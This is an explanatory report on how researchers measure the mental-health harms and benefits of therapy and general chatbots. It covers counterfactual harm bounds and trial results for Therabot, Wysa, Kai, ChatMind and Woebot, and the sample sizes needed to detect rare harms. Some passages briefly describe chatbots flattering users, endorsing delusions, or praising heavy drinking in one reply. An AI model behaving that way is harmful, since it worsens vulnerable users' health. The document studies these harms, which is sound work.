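Researchers also have to decide when to measure an outcome. Morrin and colleagues, who are mostly psychiatrists and researchers in London, argue that the harm from chatbots often builds up over days or weeks of conversation. Someone might use a chatbot compulsively, sleep badly and withdraw from friends even though the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. They want researchers to track a person's symptoms or risk over days to months instead of measuring only a single end point.

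Most safety tests grade a chatbot's replies, often only the last one. Such a grade is a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, which here is the user's health. Morrin and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, since two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and the other highly agitated. They propose following the person as well as the text, and looking for early signs after each conversation:

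- how certain the person feels about the belief
- whether they would still consider evidence against it
- how aroused they are, in the sense of keyed up or agitated
- how strongly they want to carry on chatting
- how they sleep that night and what they do afterwards

Repeated measurements can distinguish users who would look the same if measured only at the end. If one user's certainty in a delusional belief rises from 40% to 80% over a fortnight while another's stays at 80%, only the first has got worse. Researchers can also record how many messages pass before the first sign of trouble, and test whether a change to the chatbot delays it. Morrin and colleagues suggest linking patients' health records to transcripts they agree to donate, so that researchers can compare the early signs with later admissions and self-harm.

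The proposal is sensible, but it is an argument for a research programme and has little evidence behind it yet. Each sign can change for harmless reasons. People become more certain when they learn something true, and they want to continue conversations that help them. Until researchers show that these changes predict illness, the early signs are surrogate outcomes too, although they are closer to the user's health than a grade for the chatbot's reply.

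Some of the best evidence for tracking each person over time comes from therapy without chatbots. Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2024), in *Theory driven psychological therapy for persecutory delusions*, studied 64 patients who had received a six-month therapy called Feeling Safe in a trial. The average result was very good, with the therapy reducing patients' conviction in their delusions by 0.86 standard deviations compared with befriending. But patients had also rated their conviction from 0 to 100% in 767 therapy sessions, and these ratings fell into four patterns.

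| Pattern | Patients | Course of conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Very high conviction, little improvement | 14 | Still above 90% after 19 sessions |
| Very high conviction, large improvement | 9 | Still 80% after nine sessions, then down to about 15% |
| High conviction, moderate improvement | 17 | Below 50% by session 16 |
| High conviction, large improvement | 15 | Down by almost 40 points after three sessions |

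Researchers who stopped after nine sessions would have counted the nine late improvers as failures. PSYRATS totals at the start were similar in all four groups, so they would not have helped to tell the groups apart. But among patients with very high conviction, those who later improved had been more willing to accept that they might be mistaken, which gives some support to one of Morrin's early signs.

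These patterns show how patients changed but not how much of the change the therapy caused. With so few patients, the boundaries between the groups are also uncertain.

### How little anyone knows about frequency

Most research on chatbots and mental health has not yet measured outcomes like these. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) included 119 articles on harm. The harms range from reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts to emotional dependence, social withdrawal and weaker critical thinking. The review also covers faulty replies and poor protection of private data, which are sources of danger more than outcomes. Some harms appear only when the chatbot becomes unavailable. In one study, 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate described its shutdown much as people describe a bereavement.

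The review is of almost no use for estimating how common the most serious harms are. Only seven of the 119 articles were about AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on scripted messages. Of the 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented or standardised cases. Such tests show that a chatbot can give a dangerous reply, but a real user might ignore it. Diel and colleagues found no research that measured how inappropriate replies affect users' mental health.

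Dependence is the most studied harm, with 36 articles, but its measures are weak. Many questionnaires are adapted from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them properly against clinical assessments. One classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, which may reflect where the threshold was set more than how dependent the users were. One study also found evidence of reverse causation. Among the 3,843 adolescents it followed, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression.

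Diel and colleagues looked only for harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### Average effect and harm share

Even a perfect measure of the right outcome can mislead if researchers report only its average. For the five invented people used at the start to illustrate worsening, containment and relief, the chatbot's effects were −3, +3, −4, +3 and 0 points, where negative numbers are improvements. The average is −0.2, slightly in the chatbot's favour, but the chatbot left two of the five people worse off.

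Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formal way to separate the two. They assign each outcome a utility, a number for how well off the person is, and compare it with the utility the person would have had under a default action. The default plays the part of the comparator. For each person,

harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

benefit = max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

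Someone who does better than under the default has a harm of zero, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Averaging over everyone then gives

average gain in utility = average benefit − average harm

For the five people, the average benefit is 1.4 points and the average harm is 1.2, which leaves the gain of 0.2.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. The other cures 80% and kills 20%, so again 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first treatment harms nobody. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the harmless treatment, and propose giving harm extra weight in decisions.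 There are other definitions of harm, such as the one in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which is based on what caused the outcome and on a default level of utility.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a suicide attempt, the natural summary is the harm share, which is the proportion of users who had the bad outcome with the chatbot but would not have had it under the comparator. Turning a score into a yes-or-no outcome can change the harm share a lot, depending on the cutoff. If a bad outcome means ending above the starting score of 15, none of the five people counts as harmed, because the two who ended above 15 would also have done so under the comparator. If it means ending at 17 or more, one person counts as harmed.

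### Bounds on the harm share

No trial can measure the harm share directly, because nobody experiences both outcomes. But a trial can estimate p1, the rate of bad outcomes with the chatbot, and p0, the rate without it, and these two numbers limit what the harm share can be. Every user belongs to one of four groups:

| | Bad outcome without the chatbot | Fine without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome with the chatbot** | Bad either way | Harmed |
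| **Fine with it** | Protected | Fine either way |

Reading across the top row and down the left-hand column gives

p1 = harmed + bad either way

p0 = protected + bad either way

Subtracting one from the other removes the people who do badly either way:

harmed = p1 − p0 + protected

The protected share can't be negative, so the harm share is at least p1 − p0. It can't be negative itself, so if p1 is smaller than p0 the lower bound is zero. For the upper bound, everyone harmed had a bad outcome with the chatbot, so there can't be more of them than p1. Everyone harmed would also have been fine without it, so there can't be more of them than 1 − p0. Therefore

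max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ harm share ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Suppose a trial finds that 10% of people deteriorate with a chatbot and 15% without it, a difference of 5 percentage points in the chatbot's favour. The share of people who deteriorate with the chatbot but would not have done so without it could still be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The lower bound is max(0, −5%) = 0, and the upper bound is min(10%, 85%) = 10%. All three rows below fit the trial's results exactly.

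| Per 100 users | Harmed | Protected | Bad either way | Fine either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| In between | 4 | 9 | 6 | 81 |
| Most harmed | 10 | 15 | 0 | 75 |

In the top row, the chatbot protects some people and harms no one. In the bottom row, it causes every deterioration among its users but protects a larger number of other people. A trial with a million participants would estimate the 10% and 15% rates more precisely, but its results would still fit both rows.

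If the rates were reversed, with 15% deteriorating with the chatbot and 10% without it, the chatbot must have harmed at least 5% of users and might have harmed as many as 15%. These percentages are shares of the whole group. They differ from the probability of causation, which is the chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's deterioration.

### What narrows the bounds

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that the harm share can be determined exactly only when people's measured characteristics make their outcome certain either with the treatment or without it. Otherwise, the most useful step is to divide people by characteristics recorded before the study, calculate bounds on the harm share for each group, and combine them.

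Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people in the same trial have a history of mania.

| Group | People | Deteriorate with the chatbot | Deteriorate without it | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of mania | 100 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| No such history | 900 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 20 | 80 |

The overall rates are still 10% and 15%, but the harm share must now lie between 2% and 8%. Kallus found a real case of this kind in data on job-seekers in France, where moving people from a private counselling programme to a public one slightly raised the average re-employment rate. Without using the job-seekers' characteristics, Kallus could not rule out that the change harmed nobody. Using them raised the lower bound above zero, so some people must have missed out on a job they would have found under the private programme. The bounds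 do not identify these people.

Knowing who would choose to use a chatbot can also help reveal harm. Suppose half of the population would choose it, and 16% of them deteriorate with it. If the trial's rate for everyone with the chatbot is 10%, the rate among the other half must be 4%. Suppose also that 20% of the people who avoid chatbots deteriorate, and that the trial's rate without the chatbot is 15%. The people who choose chatbots would then have had a rate of 10% without one. Their rate is 6 points higher with the chatbot, so it harms at least 6% of them, or at least 3% of everyone. This calculation only works if the trial participants resemble the people outside it, and Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that the conditions for such calculations will almost never hold in practice.

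Assumptions can narrow the bounds without new data. The harm share reaches its upper bound of 10% only if everyone who deteriorates with the chatbot would not have deteriorated without it. That is hard to believe, since severe illness raises the risk of deteriorating with or without the chatbot. If people who would deteriorate without the chatbot are at least as likely as others to deteriorate with it, the harm share is at most p1 × (1 − p0), or 8.5%. Assuming that the chatbot never harms anyone would reduce the harm share to zero, but whether it harms anyone is what the study is trying to find out.

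### Objections to counting individual harm

Ranking several options by how many people they harm can produce a circular ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a tuberculosis example with six outcomes, from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | One-sixth of patients get 1, the rest get 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get 2, half get 5 |
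| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths get 3, one-sixth get 6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on none than on weak ones. These comparisons form a cycle, so they can't rank the three options. They count how many patients do better but ignore how much better or worse each one does. The average outcome takes that into account, and it is 3.5 for all three. Comparing a chatbot, a friend and no support by the share of people harmed by one relative to another could produce the same kind of cycle.

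A deeper objection is that nobody can observe who was harmed in this sense. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out that patients will almost never learn which of the four groups they belong to, so no one can check directly whether a policy meant to avoid individual harm has succeeded. They add that if the outcome is death, such a policy will in general let more people die than one that minimises deaths. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, objected to leaving it out of decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases.

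Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it, so the treatment might harm between 0% and 21% of patients. Dawid and Senn would still treat everyone, because no other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries.

This is convincing when nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed. But a high upper bound is a reason to look for characteristics that predict harm, and a company may be more responsible for a crisis that its product caused than for one that it failed to prevent. In the example with 1,000 people, both approaches lead to withholding the chatbot from those with a history of mania, because 70 of them deteriorate with it and 50 without it. The approaches can lead to different decisions only for the other 900. At worst, the chatbot harms 30 of them and protects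 100. Withholding it from them would make sense only to someone who thinks that harming one person is more than three times as bad as failing to protect another.

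## What trials of therapy chatbots have and have not shown

A randomised trial lets chance decide who uses the chatbot. If the groups are large enough, they would have done about equally well without it, so a later difference between their averages estimates the chatbot's average effect. In dozens of these trials on depression and anxiety, the chatbot users usually ended up somewhat better off than the comparison group. We can learn much less from the trials about delusional and suicidal crises, mainly because the researchers excluded most people in crisis.

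### Therabot and Wysa against waiting

Therabot is a generative chatbot, meaning a language model writes its replies. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained it on dialogues based on established psychotherapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested it on 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. At four and eight weeks, symptoms of all three conditions had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

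Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight among Therabot users. These reductions are measured from the start of the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compares the results with those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but the trial had no therapist group, so the comparison relies on different patients in other studies. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for trials against an active comparator and against in-person therapy of similar length.

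People can improve a good deal while they wait for therapy. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called Wysa on patients in London waiting for National Health Service talking therapy. Wysa draws on a fixed library of content instead of writing freely. Over 12 weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and by 2.59 without it. If the study had had no comparison group, Wysa would have appeared to reduce depression by 22%.

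Patients in both groups also came off the waiting list during the trial and had almost six sessions of therapy on average, so Meinert and colleagues were in effect comparing therapy plus Wysa with therapy alone. They had hoped to recruit 480 people but randomised only 76, of whom 46 completed the follow-up. With so few participants, the results are consistent with anything from a benefit of 2.8 points to a harm of 3.4 points.

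### Kai against group therapy

In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of three groups for 12 weeks, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*. One group of 336 used Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, while 331 students went to group therapy and 328 joined a waiting list. At the end, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the students in group therapy, and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list.

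Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* accurately reported that students responded better to the chatbot, Kai, than to in-person group therapy. But group therapy did no better than a waiting list at reducing anxiety, so Kai beat both by almost the same margin. For anxiety, the comparison with group therapy therefore adds almost nothing to the comparison with the waiting list, and it doesn't show how Kai would compare with a therapy that works.

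A second paper from the same registered trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the average scores for 977 students.

| Group | Anxiety, start | Anxiety, 12 weeks | Change | Depression, start | Depression, 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | 7.64 | 6.72 | −0.92 |
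| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 8.15 | 7.88 | −0.27 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 7.91 | 8.90 | +0.99 |

More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from the other students getting worse. Its own users improved by less than a point.

The other outcomes are more favourable to group therapy. It beat waiting by 1.25 points on depression, and Kai's further lead of 0.65 points was not statistically significant. The evidence for Kai is stronger on well-being, where group therapy beat waiting by about 3 points out of 100 and Kai beat group therapy by nearly 6. The groups did not differ on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

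Group therapy may also not have had a fair chance to work. About 20 students shared each 90-minute session, which leaves four and a half minutes per person if everyone speaks. They met once a week, while Kai's users could write whenever they felt anxious. Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, but although students were randomly assigned to Kai, they chose how much to write. Those who were already feeling better may have been more willing to continue.

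The same caution applies to a trial of another chatbot, Woebot, covered in the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Four weeks of Woebot were "noninferior" to a clinician-led therapy group, meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers accepted. This result doesn't show that Woebot helped participants unless the group therapy did.

There are further reasons to be cautious about the Kai trial. Anat Shoshani, who led it, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes the chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). The researchers registered their plans in May 2025, about a month after they started collecting data. The registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists six primary outcomes,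 but the published abstract omits one of them, substance use. Anxiety was on the list from the beginning, so the omission doesn't undermine the main result.

Dolan also reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. This could be a sensible response to feeling better, but it could also delay treatment for a student whose mild distress is the start of something serious. The follow-up lasted only three months, which may be too short to detect such delays.

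### ChatMind against ordinary ChatGPT

Most people who take their troubles to a chatbot use a general one, so it matters whether a purpose-built therapy chatbot works better. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial with 147 adults. For three weeks, 44 of them used ChatMind, which follows a therapy focused on finding the next small step a person could take. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

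| Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against questionnaires only | −2.67 | −4.74 to −0.60 |
| ChatGPT against questionnaires only | −2.47 | −4.61 to −0.34 |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | −0.19 | −2.59 to 2.20 |

A negative number favours the first group named. The confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone on this depression score, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

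ChatMind could be 2.6 points better than ChatGPT or 2.2 points worse, and either gap would be nearly as large as the whole benefit of using a chatbot in this trial, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because they needed a promotional code to get in. If a therapy chatbot is harder to use, that is part of its effect, but a better app might close the gap.

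The last row is the most useful for someone who already has ChatGPT on their phone. It gives them no good reason yet to switch to ChatMind for low mood. The trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may do better or worse.

### Thirty-nine trials together

In *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (2026), Sohn, Ha and colleagues combined the results of 39 randomised trials. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

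g ≈ (comparison average − chatbot average) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size (g) was 0.31 for depression (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46) and 0.28 for anxiety (0.05 to 0.51). If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is about 5 points, as it was among the students in the Kai trial, an effect of 0.31 is roughly one and a half points. Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as the smallest change that usually matters to a patient. A randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 59% of the time, where no effect would give 50%.

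Effects varied a lot between trials. For depression, g was 0.64 among people with a clinical condition and 0.07 among people without significant symptoms. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of this difference, since people who start with high scores have further to fall. Regression to the mean could explain a change over time, but it should have little effect on g, which compares two randomised groups, because it should lower both groups' scores by about the same amount. The difference is more likely to arise because people without symptoms have little to gain and because the trials differed in other ways.

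Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials to have a high risk of bias, usually because participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. They also found signs that small trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished. If so, the true effect is probably smaller than 0.31.

The pooled figure is also weak evidence about the chatbots that most people now use, because only eight of the trials tested generative chatbots. The rest tested programs that select from prepared replies, which can be clumsy but are unlikely to endorse someone's delusion. When Sohn and colleagues pooled the generative trials alone, the effect was not statistically significant, though with so few trials they could easily have missed a real benefit. An earlier review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found larger effects for generative chatbots than for the older kind, but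 none of the earlier reviews included more than three generative chatbots. The pooled benefit of generative chatbots is therefore still uncertain, even though single trials such as Therabot's have found clear effects.

### Waiting lists and self-reports

Besides making people feel worse, being on a waiting list may lead them to put off seeking other help. Suppose that, on a depression scale where higher scores are worse, a group of people would average 12 if they had never heard of the trial, 13 on its waiting list and 11 with the chatbot. The trial would report a benefit of 2 points, but half of that would come from harm done by the waiting list. Two points might still be the right estimate of the chatbot's benefit for a patient who would otherwise be waiting for treatment.

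Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between trials with waiting lists and trials with active comparators, although we might expect trials with waiting lists to report larger benefits. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because the trials differed in so many other ways that the analysis could have missed a moderate one.

The Kai trial allows a more direct check because it included both a waiting list and group therapy. If disappointment at having to wait had raised anxiety on the waiting list, the students in group therapy, who saw a psychologist every week, should have avoided that rise, but their anxiety rose just as much. Shoshani told Dolan that the trial took place during a long period of national stress, which would have affected everybody. Depression rose on the waiting list but not in group therapy, which could mean either that therapy prevented a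 rise or that waiting caused one.

Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have biased their answers. The PHQ-9 depression score adds up nine answers, each scored from 0 to 3. If grateful chatbot users each marked one answer a step lower than they otherwise would, and disappointed people on the waiting list each marked one a step higher, the groups would differ by 2 points with no difference in their health. Kai's reported advantage over the waiting list on depression was 1.99 points.

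Researchers can hide group assignment from participants when both groups get a chatbot. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, gave 160 adults either a partly generative version of Woebot or one that followed fixed rules. Of those with the generative version, 66% identified their group correctly, compared with 34% of those with the rule-based version. This is what we would expect if nobody could tell which version they had and two-thirds of each group guessed "generative". But a trial of this kind can only show whether one chatbot is better than another, not whether either is better than nothing.

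For delusional crises, what a questionnaire measures matters even more than who fills it in. The main outcomes of the Therabot, Kai and ChatMind trials covered depression, anxiety, eating disorders, post-traumatic stress and well-being, but not delusions or mania. A user in early mania might report boundless energy, high spirits and great satisfaction with life, which would count as improvement on a depression or well-being scale.

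### Who dropped out and who never got in

By the three-month follow-up, 36% of the students in the second Kai paper had stopped answering. In the Wysa trial, 39% of the randomised patients were missing from the results. Kuta and colleagues give two conflicting dropout rates for the ChatMind trial. The rate in a table is 52%, but according to the text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, which implies a rate of 37%.

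Losing this many participants could hide most of the harm. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and 10 of them deteriorate. If 8 of those 10 stop responding, along with 28 of the other 90, the researchers will see 2 deteriorations among the remaining 64 people and report a rate of 3% when the true rate is 10%. In the Kai trial, about the same proportion left each group, which is better than uneven losses. But the groups may still have lost different kinds of people, for example those who felt worse in one group and those who felt better in another.

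Many people most at risk could not enter the trials in the first place.

| Chatbot | Whom the researchers turned away |
|---|---|
| Therabot | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis |
| Kai | People with active suicidal thoughts, in a psychiatric crisis, or with a severe disorder such as psychosis or bipolar disorder; anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication |
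| ChatMind | Anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition |
| Woebot | People with suicidal thoughts and a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year |
| Wysa | People with suicidal thoughts, recent psychosis or more than moderate symptoms |

Flourish, an app that researchers tested on students in 2026, is further still from the question, because that trial was about improving students' wellbeing.

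These rules protect participants, and an ethics committee would probably require similar ones. But they can make a chatbot look safer than it is for the public. In the invented example of 1,000 people, the chatbot harmed some of the 100 with a history of mania. A trial that admitted only the other 900 would find that 3.3% deteriorated with the chatbot and 11.1% without it. Its researchers could correctly report a large benefit, but their data would contain no evidence of the harm to the people they had left out.

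According to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a listing of the Therabot trial, the exclusion rule applied to people "currently being treated" for the excluded conditions. Someone who was suicidal but had told nobody could therefore have joined, and so could someone in the first weeks of an undiagnosed psychosis. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were in no other treatment. The ChatMind trial had a similar gap because it excluded people for being in treatment rather than for being ill. Each trial probably included a few people at high risk, but neither recruited enough of them to study their outcomes separately.

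Participants also spent much less time with the chatbots than the people in many case reports did. Therabot's users averaged 6.2 hours over four weeks, or about 13 minutes a day, and Kai's averaged 12 minutes a day. In the ChatMind trial, the ChatGPT group was told to use it for at least ten minutes three times a week. If harm comes from talking to a chatbot for hours every night, these trials would not detect it. The loneliest students in the Kai trial spent about twice as long with it as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more, which is mildly encouraging, but they still averaged only 18 minutes a day.

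### The staff behind the chatbots

During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected the chatbot 13 times after unsuitable replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with staff oversight. We can't tell how much the staff contributed to the result, because no group used Therabot without them.

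The 13 corrections can seem rare or common depending on whether they are counted per message or per user. Users sent at least 26,000 messages, so staff corrected the chatbot about once per 2,000 messages, or once for every eight users. The count includes only the bad replies that staff noticed, and a single reply might matter a great deal to the person who received it.

The 15 interventions do not show that Therabot caused harm. Most participants were ill when they joined, and some would have had suicidal thoughts without using it. Researchers monitored what users told Therabot, but people on the waiting list had no such conversations to monitor, so staff would have found more crises in the Therabot group even if both groups had the same number. A fair comparison would need to detect crises the same way in both groups.

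The interventions could also have prevented serious events, in which case the trial would understate the risk of using Therabot without supervision. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Supervision would be hard to scale up, because at the trial's rate, a service with a million similar users would need more than 140,000 safety interventions over the same period.

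Kai also had human support. Software flagged signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations and could contact the student. Campellone and colleagues relied more on software. They filtered everything that users wrote and the language model produced, and kept messages about self-harm from reaching the model. They later reviewed 2,207 generated replies and found that none broke their rules against diagnosing, giving medical advice, using offensive language or going off topic. That result depends on what the rules covered. They did not prohibit a reply that told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

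The ChatGPT group in Kuta and colleagues' trial came closest to everyday conditions because the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. The group had 60 people, none of whom was in psychiatric treatment.

### What zero events means

Kuta and colleagues write that nobody reported a safety incident or adverse event during their trial, which followed 147 adults for three weeks. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a study, whether or not the chatbot caused it, so we would expect at least one participant to have had a panic attack, a fall or a bad bout of flu. The absence of any reports suggests that the researchers waited to hear about problems instead of asking every participant about them.

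Many trials report even less. Sohn and colleagues found no sign of systematic safety monitoring and no data on adverse events in 23 of their 39 trials, so readers can't assume that nothing went wrong in those 23. In the Wysa trial, the researchers planned to phone each participant after three weeks to ask about adverse events, a simple way to avoid relying on people to report problems unprompted.

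Even a careful search that finds nothing leaves room for a substantial risk. If each user has a probability p of a serious event during the trial, and events are independent, then among n users

chance of no events = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest risk that reasonably fits a count of zero, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce zero only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

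p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if none of Therabot's 106 users had a serious event, the trial would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 3 ÷ 106, or 2.8%. The table applies the rule to each group, assuming that no serious event occurred in any of them.

| Group | Users | Length of trial | Highest rate compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | 44 | 3 weeks | 6.8% |
| ChatGPT, in the same trial | 60 | 3 weeks | 5.0% |
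| Woebot, generative version | 81 | 2 weeks | 3.7% |
| Therabot | 106 | 8 weeks | 2.8% |
| Kai | 336 | 12 weeks | 0.9% |

Campellone and colleagues monitored both the conversations with Woebot and the study's questionnaires, and reported no serious events. This is good news, but it doesn't rule out a serious-event rate of one in 30 over two weeks.

We can compare these limits with the rate of suicide attempts among American adults, which was about 0.6% in 2023 (1.5 million attempts). At that rate, 106 people would make about 0.1 attempts in eight weeks. If a chatbot made attempts ten times as common, we would still expect only about one, and the chance of seeing none would be more than one in three. This is only a rough guide, because people with depression attempt suicide more often than the general public, while the trial's exclusions would lower the rate among participants. Still, it shows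 that a trial of Therabot's size could miss either a very large increase in risk or the prevention of every attempt.

The rule also works only if the researchers would have noticed every event. Only 28 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group completed the final survey. If the researchers could learn of events only through that survey, the limit would be 3 ÷ 28, or about 11%. The limit also covers events from any cause, not just those the chatbot caused.

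Combining trials would help a great deal if they had all looked for harm in the same way. The depression trials that Sohn and colleagues pooled had 7,401 participants. If half of those participants had used a chatbot and none of that half had suffered a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of such events would fall below 0.1%. Nobody can do that calculation with the existing trials, because more than half have no safety data.

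## Designing a randomised trial that can detect harm

A therapy-chatbot trial with a hundred users could miss even a tenfold rise in suicide attempts. To detect harm, researchers need far more participants, including some at high risk, and outcome data on nearly all of them. They also have to keep participants safe, which limits the conditions they can assign and can change the result.

### How many people a trial needs

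Suppose that a share p0 of people attempt suicide without a chatbot and a share p1 with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. Each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

people. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For a rise in attempts from 3% to 4%, the bracket is 0.0675 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 5,300.

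| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Attempts rise from 3% to 4% | 5,300 |
| Attempts rise from 9% to 12%, in people at high risk | 1,600 |
| Suicide deaths in a year rise from 14 to 21 per 100,000 | 560,000 |
| Suicide deaths in a year rise from 14 to 14.7 per 100,000 | 46 million |

The last row shows a 5% increase, which would be too small to detect in national death counts. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of participants needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

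Delusions are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can score every participant's conviction. They need only about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Recruiting people at high risk also reduces the number of participants needed, but researchers are most reluctant to expose these people to a possible danger.

### What researchers can ethically randomise

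A researcher who suspects that flattery worsens delusions cannot assign people in the first weeks of psychosis to a flattering chatbot to see whether they get worse. Consent doesn't solve the problem, because someone who is becoming delusional may be unable to weigh the risk. Participants may also act on what the chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

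This objection rules out making a chatbot more dangerous than the ones people already use. It is weaker when every participant gets something a doctor or company might reasonably have given them anyway.

| What chance decides | What researchers learn |
|---|---|
| Who gets a supervised chatbot on top of usual care | Whether adding it helps or harms, with supervision included |
| Whom researchers encourage to start or stop using a chatbot | The effect on people who respond to encouragement |
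| Who gets a safer version and who gets the standard one | The effect of the difference between the versions |
| Who gets a safety update now and who gets it next month | The effect of the update during that month |

Comparing a chatbot designed to be safer with the standard version is acceptable only while there is real doubt about which is better. There often is, because a less warm chatbot may endorse fewer delusions but leave a lonely user feeling rejected, or lead them to switch to a worse product.

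The timing of an update raises the same issue on a larger scale. Suppose that an update would cut yearly suicide deaths among users from 21 to 14 per 100,000. To detect this by giving one group the update a month later than the other, a company would need about 6.7 million people per group. OpenAI is one of the few companies with enough users. But about 39 more people would die in the delayed group. A company that already knew the update worked could not justify that delay. It could justify randomising the order if it had to release the update gradually anyway, or if it didn't know whether the update would help. If it updates everyone at once, researchers have to rely on changes over time, which are harder to interpret.

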